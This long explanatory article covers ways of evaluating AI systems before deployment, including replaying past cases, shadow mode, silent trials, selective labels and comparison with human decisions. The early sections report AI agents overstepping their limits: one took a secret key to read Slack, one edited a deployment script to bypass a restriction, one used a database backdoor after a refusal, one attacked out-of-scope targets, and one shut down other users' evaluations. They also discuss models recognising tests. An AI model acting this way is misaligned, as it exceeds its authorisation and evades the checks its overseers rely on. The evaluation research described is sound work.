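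The total conceals at least one change for the worse, since flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one of the severity 3 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking for permission. In another, a user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch of the code. The deployment script allowed only the main branch, so Astra edited it to make an exception. Both users had asked for a result but had not authorised the steps Astra took. A claims agent told to settle an urgent claim could make the same kind of mistake by raising its own payment limit.

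Replay also found behaviour that a purpose-built test had missed. When a safety check refused a command in that test, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. During the replay, however, a user asked Astra to add fake accounts to a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, Astra used an administrative connection to create the accounts directly in the database. OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in such tests will not necessarily respect every restriction elsewhere.

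OpenAI regards the replay as evidence about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ. The 0.063% figure applies even less to an insurer's claims, but an insurer could copy the design by running the old and new agents on the same closed claims with the same simulator.

### Whether Astra knew it was in a replay

GPT-5.2 showed no more signs of evaluation awareness in replayed chats than in real ones. In replayed tasks with tools, however, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

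Some of that difference may come from Astra rather than the simulation. The original runs came from several models, and Astra may be more likely than they are to remark that a task may be a test, even in real work. Sol did the same tasks with the same simulator and showed awareness in only 2.8% of runs, so the simulator alone cannot explain Astra's rate. But Astra may also be better than Sol at detecting the simulator's mistakes. Counting the same kind of remark in Astra's real Codex work would help to separate these explanations.

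OpenAI also measured how often models reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor their work. The rates were almost identical in production and simulation, which OpenAI takes as support for the method. That similarity is hard to reconcile with the gap in evaluation awareness, since the two measures overlap.

OpenAI's main reply is that the improvement remains when it excludes every task on which either model showed awareness of being tested. On the remaining tasks, at least 87% of the total, Astra had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. This is fairly strong evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Even if Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, that would reduce its flags by only about 10%, unless those tasks were also the ones most likely to cause trouble, and excluding them deals with that possibility.

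Critics outside the company object that Astra may recognise many more replays than it mentions. Unstated recognition could explain the whole improvement only if it suppressed about half of Astra's serious misbehaviour. The flag counts cannot rule this out, though they provide no evidence for it.

OpenAI's other defence is the realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judged the simulated Astra run to be the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. OpenAI considers this more informative about evaluation awareness than the comparison with the original traffic, because that traffic came from a mixture of models. But under the simple model above, a win rate of 42.6% means that the judge recognised about 15% of the simulated runs, which is easily compatible with Astra noticing something wrong in 9.6% of them. The judge may also have reacted to differences in style between Astra and the older models rather than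 to the simulated tools.

The critics also note that a test with Sol as the judge does not show what Astra can detect. They suggest having Sol redo its own old tasks and asking Astra to pick out the real runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence that the choice of judge matters. Outside evaluators asked Claude models to distinguish real deployment records from reproductions of deployment tasks made with evaluation software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 66% of the time and an early version of Mythos Preview 78%. With a different method of reproducing the tasks, Sonnet scored 68%, Mythos Preview 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 80%. A test with a single judge can therefore understate how recognisable a replay is, and the newest model is not always the best at detecting one.

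Awareness of being tested could also bias a forecast in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which language models simulated every tool. In some runs, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute could not say how much this influenced Astra's actions. It also noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope.

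### Replaying the moment before the damage

Analysts can avoid most of the difficulty of simulating tools by testing only the model's next action, because they then don't have to simulate what happens afterwards. Anthropic searched internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for cases in which a model had acted destructively, for example by deleting files or stopping jobs without explicit permission. It cut each record just before the destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next action. A language model then judged whether that action was destructive.

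The rates of destructive action were below 50%, although every record came from a session in which a model had gone on to do damage. Anthropic takes this as a sign that such behaviour is abnormal. Some of the drop from 100% would be expected anyway, because a model's choices vary between runs and a search for sessions that ended badly will pick up some in which the model made an unlikely choice.

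Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the records. For example, suppose the old agent at the claims desk wrongly closes 50 of 10,000 claims, and the insurer replays only those 50. The candidate wrongly closes ten of them, so it looks much safer. But it might also wrongly close 40 claims that the old agent handled correctly. The two agents would then be equally bad, but the replay would include none of those 40 claims. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in a related test that also starts from sessions with known problems. Using records from both models, as Anthropic did here, helps because each model is then also tested on situations in which the other failed.

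Even without this bias, a manager could not use the result to estimate how many incidents to expect, because it covers only situations that have already led to damage. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky cases, then correcting for their overrepresentation when estimating the overall error rate. If 2% of claims are high-risk and the agent mishandles 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. The insurer would have to define "high-risk" using information available before the agent acts.

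An agent can also avoid doing damage by doing very little. In a separate test with invented tasks and simulated tools, Anthropic counted failures to make a reasonable attempt as well as destructive actions. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and failed to make a reasonable attempt in another 0.5%. An insurer should count both too, because otherwise an agent that passes every difficult claim to a colleague will get a perfect safety score.

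Anthropic also replayed ordinary work before it gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview as a coding agent. During a 24-hour review, it ran the model on a week of real internal coding prompts, alongside about a dozen other kinds of tests. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and made the model available internally on 24 February 2026. It later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and the model shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

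The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only after Anthropic staff had started using the model in their own work, under monitoring. Anthropic explains that the worst failures were rare and that its tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long agent sessions. A similar check at the claims desk could miss a fault simply because it is rare. Replaying a full week of claims, about 2,300, would have about a 79% chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in 10,000.

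## Running a model silently on live cases

In shadow mode, the model runs on live claims but nobody acts on its output. This step comes between replaying closed claims and letting the model decide open ones.

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a stolen bicycle. The software sends one copy of the claim to a clerk and another to the model. The model reads the form and the receipt, looks up the policy and records "approve". The software logs this decision and prevents the model from writing to the customer or issuing a payment. The clerk, who has not seen the model's decision, later refuses the claim. Months later, an analyst looks for an appeal or a fraud finding and scores both decisions against any that exist.

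The insurer should freeze the model, its instructions and any approval threshold before the run starts. If the team tunes the model on the same claims it uses for scoring, the score will be too high. Whoever establishes the correct answer should also not see the model's decisions, because a fraud investigator who knows the model approved a claim may search less hard.

In medicine, running a model silently on live cases is usually called a silent trial. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also list the names "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". They argue that hospitals lack evidence of how AI products perform on their own patients.

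### What live data adds to replay

A replay is reliable only if analysts accurately reconstruct the case file as it stood on the day of the decision. Mistakes can give the model information from after that day, a fault known as data leakage. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtle case in a model built to predict which tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would become homeless. One of the best predictors was whether the county had a person's real age on file or had filled in an estimate. The source database overwrote its age field whenever someone dealt with a programme that asked for their age, even after the prediction date. The field therefore revealed which people later sought help from social services.

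The claims desk could have the same problem with a field that stays empty until the fraud team opens an investigation. Shadow mode prevents this only if the model receives each claim before staff add later information to it. If the software sends the day's claims to the model overnight, the model may read notes that clerks made that afternoon. The log needs to include both when the model received each claim and when the clerk decided it.

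By the time a claim closes, someone has also obtained the missing receipt, corrected the policy number and rotated the scanned form. The live model gets the claim before any of that, so it must either decide on an incomplete file or wait. Shadow mode shows how often this happens. It also shows how the system performs when the policy database is slow or a storm brings a week's claims in one day, which a replay at the analysts' own pace would not show.

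Live cases may differ from those the developers used to test the model. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. Its performance fell in a silent trial because the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys, and the data formats had all changed. The paper adds that reviewing these differences first could have saved time and resources. Before a shadow run, an insurer could similarly compare recent claims with the supplier's test cases.

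Shadow mode works better for a model that reads a file and gives one decision than for an agent. A silent agent can search the live policy database, but if it tries to get a plumber's report that the clerk never requested, nobody will send one, so the analysts will be missing that information, as they would be in a replay.

### What medical silent trials measure

Medicine has the largest body of published silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, Melissa McCradden and colleagues reviewed it in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026). They found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met their criteria for a silent evaluation. The studies used different names for silent trials, gave different reasons for running them and reported different things, so the reviewers could not determine how well silent trials predict later performance.

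Nearly all the studies reported technical scores, such as precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of true cases it finds) and AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random false one). Far fewer checked the outputs against the facts established in the clinic where the model was running, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. The studies also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the model. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov criticizes some trials for concentrating on metrics of no clinical use. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but McCradden leads a project to write some.

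The lack of local checking matters because a precision score depends on what counts as correct. In the hydronephrosis trial described in *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient had surgery. The researchers acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement, the patient's preferences and changing guidelines. If a model recognised an obstruction that the surgeon missed, its score would fall. Treating the clerk's decision as the right answer at the claims desk would likewise measure agreement with clerks rather than accuracy.

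El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in a broader review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. They looked for peer-reviewed evidence on clinical AI after the development stage and included only 18 studies, many of them in radiology. They describe the silent phase as "conceptually unsettled". An insurer can borrow the basic design from medicine, but it will not find an agreed standard for how long to run a trial or what result is good enough.

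### A hospital trial and a housing trial

The length of a hospital stay is a convenient label because every admission ends, and a silent prediction doesn't affect when it does. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model tested at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which uses data from the first day to predict whether a child will stay for one to three days or more than three. The hospital ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

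| Measure | Test set | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.776 |
| Share of short stays identified | 0.79 | 0.704 |
| Share of long stays identified | 0.91 | 0.818 |
| Precision for short stays | 0.80 | 0.714 |
| Precision for long stays | 0.90 | 0.822 |

The error rate rose from 12% on the hospital's test set to about 22% in the silent run, so Rigny and colleagues are generous in describing the two results as consistent. Over 1,052 admissions, the model made about 236 wrong predictions, compared with the 126 expected at a 12% error rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given that the test set had 302 cases.

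The published figures imply that short stays, which the model predicts less accurately, made up about a quarter of the test cases and over a third of the live admissions. If the model had kept its test error rates for both short and longer stays, this change in the mix would have lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Most of the ten-point fall must therefore come from worse predictions within each group. Incomplete first-day records or changes in hospital practice could have caused this.

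The paper also reports that a model beat a panel of six clinicians. That comparison used 50 test patients and a different model, so the silent run doesn't show whether the live predictions were better than the staff's.

Allegheny County gives rental assistance to tenants who ask for it, roughly in the order in which they apply. Vajiac and colleagues used a model to look for the tenants most at risk of homelessness, including those who never apply. Using data available on 1 September 2022, the model listed the 100 tenants it ranked most likely to use homelessness services within 12 months. The county continued to distribute money as usual, and the researchers had to wait a year for the outcomes.

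Of the 100 people on the list, 22 used homelessness services during the following year, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction. This is close to the model's average precision of 20% on historical data, so the silent run gives no sign that leakage had inflated the earlier result. The list also included 17 people who had not applied for help, received none and became homeless, the group a proactive programme is meant to reach.

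With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 22% runs from about 15% to 31%. A simple rule that needs no machine learning, listing the people who had most recently been homeless, averaged 15% on historical data. The evidence that the model is better than this rule therefore comes from the historical tests, which covered many more lists. Applying the rule silently to the same tenants would have provided a direct comparison with little extra work.

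The result also depends on whether the county's rental assistance worked. Twelve people on the list received it, and four of them used homelessness services anyway. The other eight did not, perhaps because the money helped or because they never would have. The list contained 22 correct predictions if assistance made no difference, and 30 if it kept all eight from using those services. Vajiac and colleagues assume that assistance works, so they treat 22% as a lower bound.

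The trial cannot show how many people the model's list would have kept out of homelessness, which is what the county most wants to know. In an earlier study in Chicago, people who called for help when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months than those who called when there were none. Applying that figure to the 17 people the county missed would give an estimate of about 13 fewer cases. But unlike the Chicago callers, the 17 had not sought help, so the money might affect them differently.

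Some silent trials end before the outcomes are known. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested a system that selects chest X-rays for urgent reading, running it silently on 13,802 X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months in 2024. Two months is too short to find out which patients have lung cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1%, or 138 people, did. They estimated the system's sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancer, of whom it flagged 95.9%.

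The silent run measured workload, which requires no labels. The researchers' chosen settings would send 21.6% of X-rays for urgent reading, compared with 10.8% and 37.9% for two alternatives. But the share of flagged patients who have cancer depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of detectable cancer. It is 4.4% if one patient in 100 has detectable cancer, and about 2.2% or 8.9% if the true rate is half or double that.

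The 95.9% sensitivity figure is also limited to cancers where a radiologist had already noticed something. The researchers left out patients whose original X-ray report described no abnormality, reasoning that faster reading would not have helped them, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to cancers that radiologists overlooked.

### When the outcome depends on the human decision

The stolen bicycle claim shows why waiting longer doesn't always help. The clerk refused the claim, so no outcome will show whether the model was right to approve it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. In its main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and the court can observe whether the defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg and other colleagues examined the same problem in a larger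 study of bail decisions in 2018.

Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where models look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. The diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so labels exist only for patients whose doctors ordered one. Those patients are more likely to be ill than the rest, so a model's precision among them may not hold for everyone who has an electrocardiogram, the group that would benefit most from screening.

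Suppose a shadow run at the claims desk covers 1,000 claims. A "bad" claim here is one that the insurer should not pay.

| | Clerk approves | Clerk refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 850 claims, 17 bad | 50 claims, outcome unknown |
| Model refuses | 50 claims, 10 bad | 50 claims, outcome unknown |

The clerks approved 900 claims and 27 were bad, or 3.0%. The model also approved 900, but the insurer knows the outcome of only 850. If *b* is the number of bad claims among the other 50, then

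bad share of the model's approvals = (17 + *b*) / 900

The share is 17/900, or 1.9%, if all 50 claims were good, and 67/900, or 7.4%, if all were bad. The model makes fewer bad payments than the clerks only if *b* is less than ten, and we can't tell from the shadow run whether it is. A longer run wouldn't narrow the range, because the number of unknown outcomes would grow in proportion, to about 500 for 10,000 claims.

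The asymmetry in the table is typical. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met it while advising a company that made small loans. He could check the model's stricter decisions, because loan officers had made those loans and the company knew who repaid. He could not check its more generous ones. He gives a general expression, based on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for the width of the range when an analyst compares the cost of the model's errors with that of people's errors:

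width = (1 + ℓ) × (share of cases that people refuse and the model approves)

Here ℓ is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful payment. If the insurer considers them equally costly, ℓ is 1 and the width is 2 × 5%, or ten percentage points. In the example, the model's error rate could be anywhere from two points below the clerks' to eight points above. The factor of two arises because either the clerk or the model is wrong on each of the 50 disputed claims, so changing a claim's label removes an error from one and adds an error to the other. The 50 claims that both refused do not affect the comparison, since the clerk and the model were either both right or both wrong.

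The expression is useful before a trial starts. A model that approves only claims the clerks would also approve has a range of zero width, so the insurer could evaluate it completely as a second check on payments. A model meant to reduce wrongful refusals will have a wide range, because its value would come from approving claims the clerks refused, and those claims have no outcome.

### Narrowing the range with existing records

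The 50 disputed claims may not resemble the claims that both the model and the clerks approved, because the clerks may have refused them for reasons that are not in the file, such as a customer's story changing on the telephone. Of the claims that both approved, 2% were bad. Applying that rate to the disputed claims gives an estimate of one bad claim in 50, which could be wrong. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an analyst can obtain a single figure by assuming that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of approval. When people act on information that the model lacks, the paper offers a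 range instead.

Differences between clerks can provide better evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the cases approved by the most lenient decision-maker. Suppose the most lenient clerk approves 950 of every 1,000 claims and the average clerk approves 900. If claims are allocated at random, both clerks receive a similar mix. The analyst uses the model to rank the lenient clerk's 950 approvals by risk and removes the 50 riskiest. The insurer paid the remaining 900, so it knows how many were bad and can compare that number with the 27 bad claims among the average clerk's 900.

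Contraction needs no assumption about what clerks notice on the telephone. But it tests the model only as a filter on the most lenient clerk's approvals, so it provides no information about claims she would refuse. It also fails if supervisors give her the easy claims. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

A randomised comparison between two groups of people narrows the range further. Suppose the desk randomly assigns some claims to a second group of clerks, who use a quicker checklist. Of every 900 claims the model approves, the second group approves 840, and 25 of those are bad. These figures alone give a range of 25 to 85 bad claims, while the original clerks' figures give 17 to 67. Both groups received the same mix of claims, so both ranges must hold, and the model's 900 approvals contain between 25 and 67 bad ones, or 2.8% to 7.4%.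 D'Amour shows how to choose the most informative outcomes from each group in this way.

The insurer could also ask a senior assessor to investigate the 50 disputed claims. This is probably the quickest option, but it provides another human opinion instead of an outcome, and the assessor would lack any evidence of fraud that paying the claims might have exposed.

### Randomising some decisions

The most reliable way to learn what happens to refused claims is to pay some of them. Suppose the desk handles 10,000 claims in a month. Clerks record their decisions as usual, and a lottery then picks 10% of the 500 disputed claims, which clerks refused and the model would approve, and pays them. The analyst counts each outcome in inverse proportion to its chance of being seen:

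estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ × 1[*a*ᵢ = π(*x*ᵢ)] / *p*ᵢ

In this formula, *n* is the number of claims, π(*x*ᵢ) is the model's decision on claim *i*, and *a*ᵢ is what the insurer did. The term 1[*a*ᵢ = π(*x*ᵢ)] is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The outcome *r*ᵢ is 1 for a bad payment and 0 for anything else, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the insurer would take the action it took. Statisticians call *p*ᵢ the propensity and the method inverse-propensity weighting. Off-policy evaluation means using records made under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed.

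The insurer always pays a claim that the clerk approves, so each of the 170 bad claims that both the clerk and the model approved has a weight of 1. Suppose the lottery pays 50 disputed claims and 12 of them turn out to be bad. Each of those 12 has a weight of 10, since it represents ten claims that had the same chance of being paid. The estimate is 170 + 12 × 10 = 290 bad payments, which is 2.9% of all 10,000 claims and 3.2% of the 9,000 that the model approved.

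This is much more informative than a range from 1.9% to 7.4%, but it is still uncertain. If *B* of the disputed claims are really bad and the lottery pays each with probability *p*, the estimate of *B* has a variance of

*B*(1 − *p*) / *p*

When *B* is 120 and *p* is 0.1, the standard error is about 33, which gives a 95% interval of 56 to 184 bad claims. The model's bad share would then be between 2.5% and 3.9%, a range that includes the clerks' 3.0%. If the insurer paid only 1% of the disputed claims, the standard error would rise to 109, and one month's result would be almost useless. Running the 10% lottery for a year would narrow the interval to about 3.0% to 3.4%, provided nothing else changed. By then the insurer would have paid 600 claims against its clerks' judgement, about 144 of them bad.

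### The replay estimator

Websites can randomise much more freely. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked on choosing news stories for Yahoo!'s front page, where a poor choice loses a click. Their method is also called replay, but unlike case replay, it relies on random choices in the log.

For some visitors, the site picks a story at random and records whether the visitor clicks. To test a new algorithm, the analyst goes through these visits in order and checks which story the algorithm would have shown. If that is the story the visitor saw, the analyst keeps the visit and lets the algorithm learn from the click result. Otherwise the analyst discards the visit. The algorithm's score is the average number of clicks per retained visit. Because the site chose the stories at random, the retained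 visits are a fair sample of the visits the algorithm would have handled, and the score is an unbiased estimate.

Li and colleagues proved this, and their comparison with live tests of several algorithms supported the method's accuracy. An earlier paper on the same application, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), explains the method's advantage over a simulator, whose model of visitor behavior introduces bias.

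The method wastes most of the data, because with 20 stories to choose from, only about one visit in 20 will match. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that this causes trouble if conditions change quickly. A news story may stay on the page for only a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls steadily. An algorithm that keeps one visit in 20 has far fewer chances to learn about a story before it disappears than it would in real use. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra visits involve different stories. The same problem would affect a claims model that learns from each month's outcomes, but not one that never updates itself.

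### Why randomising is often impossible

Both formulas require overlap, meaning that every decision the model might make had some chance of happening in practice. If *p*ᵢ is zero, no weight can make up for the missing outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption when labels are selective. Some cases are so clear that people always make the same decision. For example, no insurer will enter a claim with an obviously forged receipt in a lottery. The insurer can exclude such claims, but the estimate then applies only to the others, and it would be wise to keep the excluded types away from the model too.

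The insurer's lottery is comparatively mild because it only pays more people, whereas randomly refusing valid claims would break the insurer's promise to its customers. However, fraudsters who learn that some refused claims are paid anyway have a reason to submit more.

The objections to a randomised trial are stronger in public services. Vajiac and colleagues planned one for rental assistance in Allegheny County, but recognised that the county would have to turn away some eligible applicants who would otherwise have received help. As a substitute, they were considering comparing people who happened to call the helpline when the waiting list was full or the money had run out with people who called when help was available. This would not require the county to refuse anyone extra, but the comparison is sound only if the two groups are otherwise alike.

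Joshi and colleagues mention "safe micro-randomization" as a possible strategy for medical AI. An insurer could try something similar by limiting randomization to small claims on which two senior assessors disagree. Either decision would then be defensible, although the result would apply only to claims of that kind.

### How people respond to the advice

If the insurer plans to have the model advise clerks instead of deciding alone, the shadow run cannot show how clerks respond to the advice, which is an essential part of the system. They might ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

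*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied a risk-scoring tool in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, based on the defendant's age and criminal history, but judges saw it only in randomly chosen hearings. In the other 943 hearings, the tool was in effect running silently. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant without it, so the outcome of that release could be observed. In another 89, the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have, so the outcome under the tool's recommendation is unknown.

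In the 948 hearings with advice, judges agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions became no more accurate. Analyzing the silent hearings alone could not have established either result. The tool by itself tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because its recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

This kind of comparison works even with selective labels, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of cases. Suppose clerks who see the model's advice refuse ten more claims per 1,000 than clerks who don't, and make three fewer bad payments. Three of the ten extra refusals must have been right and seven wrong, so the advice caused a net increase of four errors per 1,000 claims. The insurer can work this out without knowing whether any particular refusal was right.

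The claims desk could use the same design by running the model on every claim and showing clerks its recommendation for a random half. The other half would continue as a shadow run, and clerks would still make every decision. A trial of a few weeks might not reveal the long-term effect, because clerks may check the advice carefully at first and less carefully once they are used to it.

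## Comparing the model's decisions with human decisions

A shadow run gives the insurer two decisions on every claim, one from a clerk and one from the model. The insurer can count how often they match. In divergence analysis, it also examines the claims on which they differ, looks for the reasons, and asks a third person which decision was right.

1. Before the run, the analysts write down which decisions count as the same. If the clerk pays £400 of a £450 claim and the model would pay all of it, they need a rule for whether that is a divergence.
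2. The clerk and the model decide each claim from the same file, and neither has access to the other's decision.
3. The analysts count the pairs of decisions in a table and sort the divergences by direction and by the sum at stake.
4. A senior assessor who has seen neither decision judges the divergent claims, mixed with a random sample of claims on which the clerk and the model agreed.
5. The analysts compare both decisions with the assessor's and record the cause of each divergence.

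The fourth step mixes disputed claims with agreed ones because an assessor who received only disputed claims would know that each one was doubtful, and might look harder for reasons to refuse it. She would also never see the mistakes that the clerk and the model both make.

### Why 90% agreement can mean little

These are the 1,000 claims from the shadow run:

| | Clerk approves | Clerk refuses | Total |
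|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Model refuses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The clerks and the model agree on 900 claims, or 90%. The model approves as many claims as the clerks do, so a manager who compared only the monthly totals would see no difference.

Much of this agreement would occur by chance. A model that approved 90% of claims at random, without reading them, would approve 81% along with the clerks (0.9 × 0.9) and refuse another 1% along with them (0.1 × 0.1). That makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

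κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here agreement was eight percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, so kappa is about 0.44. With 1,000 claims, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.54.

If clerks approve 90% of claims, a model that approves every claim will agree with them 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so the model's kappa is zero.

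Managers may learn more from a figure that needs no correction. The model approved 50 of the 100 claims that the clerks refused. This is hard to see in the average because the clerks approved 900 other claims, and the model agreed with them on 94% of those.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases. At another desk that handles only suspicious claims, where the clerks and the model each refuse half, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Comparing kappas between desks with different refusal rates is therefore risky, and so is applying a general rule about what counts as a good kappa. Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures whether the clerks or the model were right.

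### Who was right

The insurer can use outcomes to judge half of the divergences. Of the 50 claims that the clerks paid and the model would have refused, ten turned out to be bad, so the model was right on ten and the clerks on 40. The 50 that only the clerks refused have no outcomes, because nobody paid them, so the insurer has to rely on the assessor. If she would refuse 12 and pay 38, the clerks were right on 12 and the model on 38.

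Over all 100 divergences, the model made 52 mistakes and the clerks made 48. If *b* is the number of claims that only the model got wrong, *c* the number that only the clerks got wrong, and *n* the number of claims, then

difference in error rates = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (52 − 48) / 1,000 = 0.4 percentage points

The standard error is about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*, or one percentage point. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 2.4 points in the clerks' favour to 1.6 in the model's. At least 24,000 claims would be needed to show that a gap as small as 0.4 points is real.

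The clerks and the model also made some of the same mistakes. Both approved 17 bad claims, more than the ten that only the model would have stopped. An insurer that can't wait for outcomes has to search for such claims, and an assessor who read 150 of the 850 joint approvals would expect to find about three. Suppose she also reads the 50 joint refusals and would have paid five of them. The clerks' error rate is then 7.0% and the model's is 7.4%. If the clerks' decisions were treated as correct, the reported error rates would be 0% for the clerks and 10% for the model.

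A simple count of mistakes gives a £60 bicycle light the same weight as a £40,000 roof, so the analysts should also add up the money involved. In this example the clerks made slightly fewer bad payments and slightly fewer wrongful refusals than the model, but a few large claims could still make the clerks' mistakes larger in total value.

The cause of a divergence determines what the insurer should do about it:

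| Cause | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The clerk telephoned the customer, and the model had only the form | Add call notes to the file, or leave such claims to clerks |
| Misreading by the model | It took a repair quotation for a paid invoice | Report the fault and test the corrected version |
| Slip by the clerk | She overlooked an exclusion in the policy | Count it in the model's favour |
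| Unwritten rule | Clerks pay small claims from long-standing customers without a receipt | Write the rule down or abolish it |
| Judgement | A customer left a bicycle locked to a weak fence, and the policy requires "reasonable care" | Ask several assessors and expect them to differ |

Only the second of these is clearly a fault in the model. If the model's decisions differ from human decisions mostly because of telephone calls, a more capable model will make little difference.

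### People as an imperfect standard

Two competent people often reach different decisions on the same case. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports how far people agreed in ten sets of human judgements. Experts assessing the emotional support that language models gave to queer youth agreed in 69% of paired judgements. Experts comparing two chatbot conversations agreed in 66%. Even on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, people agreed only 86% of the time. The corresponding figures on a version of kappa for larger groups were 0.53, 0.49 and 0.74.

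The insurer can measure how well clerks agree with each other by having two of them independently decide the same 1,000 claims. Suppose each clerk refuses 10% of the claims and they agree on 91%, which gives a kappa of 0.50. The model's kappa of 0.44 is much closer to that than to a perfect score of 1.

Past bias is harder to deal with. Suppose clerks have long asked customers from one part of town for extra receipts and refused those who had none. A model that learned the same habit would agree with the clerks more often than one that treated everyone alike. A blinded assessor might not correct this, even with the addresses removed. The refused customers' files would contain an unanswered request for receipts, while files from elsewhere would contain no request, so the refusals would look justified. Analysts would have to compare how often clerks asked for extra receipts in different areas,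 as well as what they decided.

### Testing the model against the spread among people

When clerks disagree with each other, an insurer can check whether the model's decisions match the group's as closely as another clerk's would. Calderon and colleagues devised a statistical test for this, called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three annotators, the people who label examples.

At the claims desk, three clerks and the model would each decide the same 100 claims. The analysts set clerk A aside and check, claim by claim, whether she or the model matches the other two clerks better. They then calculate two shares:

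- ρᶠ is the share of claims on which the model matches the other clerks at least as well as clerk A does.
- ρʰ is the share on which clerk A matches them at least as well as the model does.

Ties count towards both. The model beats clerk A if a paired t-test shows, with enough confidence, that

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

The allowance ε accounts for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for online crowd-workers. The analysts repeat the comparison for clerks B and C, correct for running several related tests, and pass the model if it beats at least half of the clerks.

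The difference ρʰ − ρᶠ is the number of claims on which the model does worse than clerk A, minus the number on which it does better, divided by the total. With an ε of 0.2, the model can be worse on a net 19 claims in 100 and still be within the allowance. Choosing ε is a decision about costs that the insurer would have to make before seeing the results.

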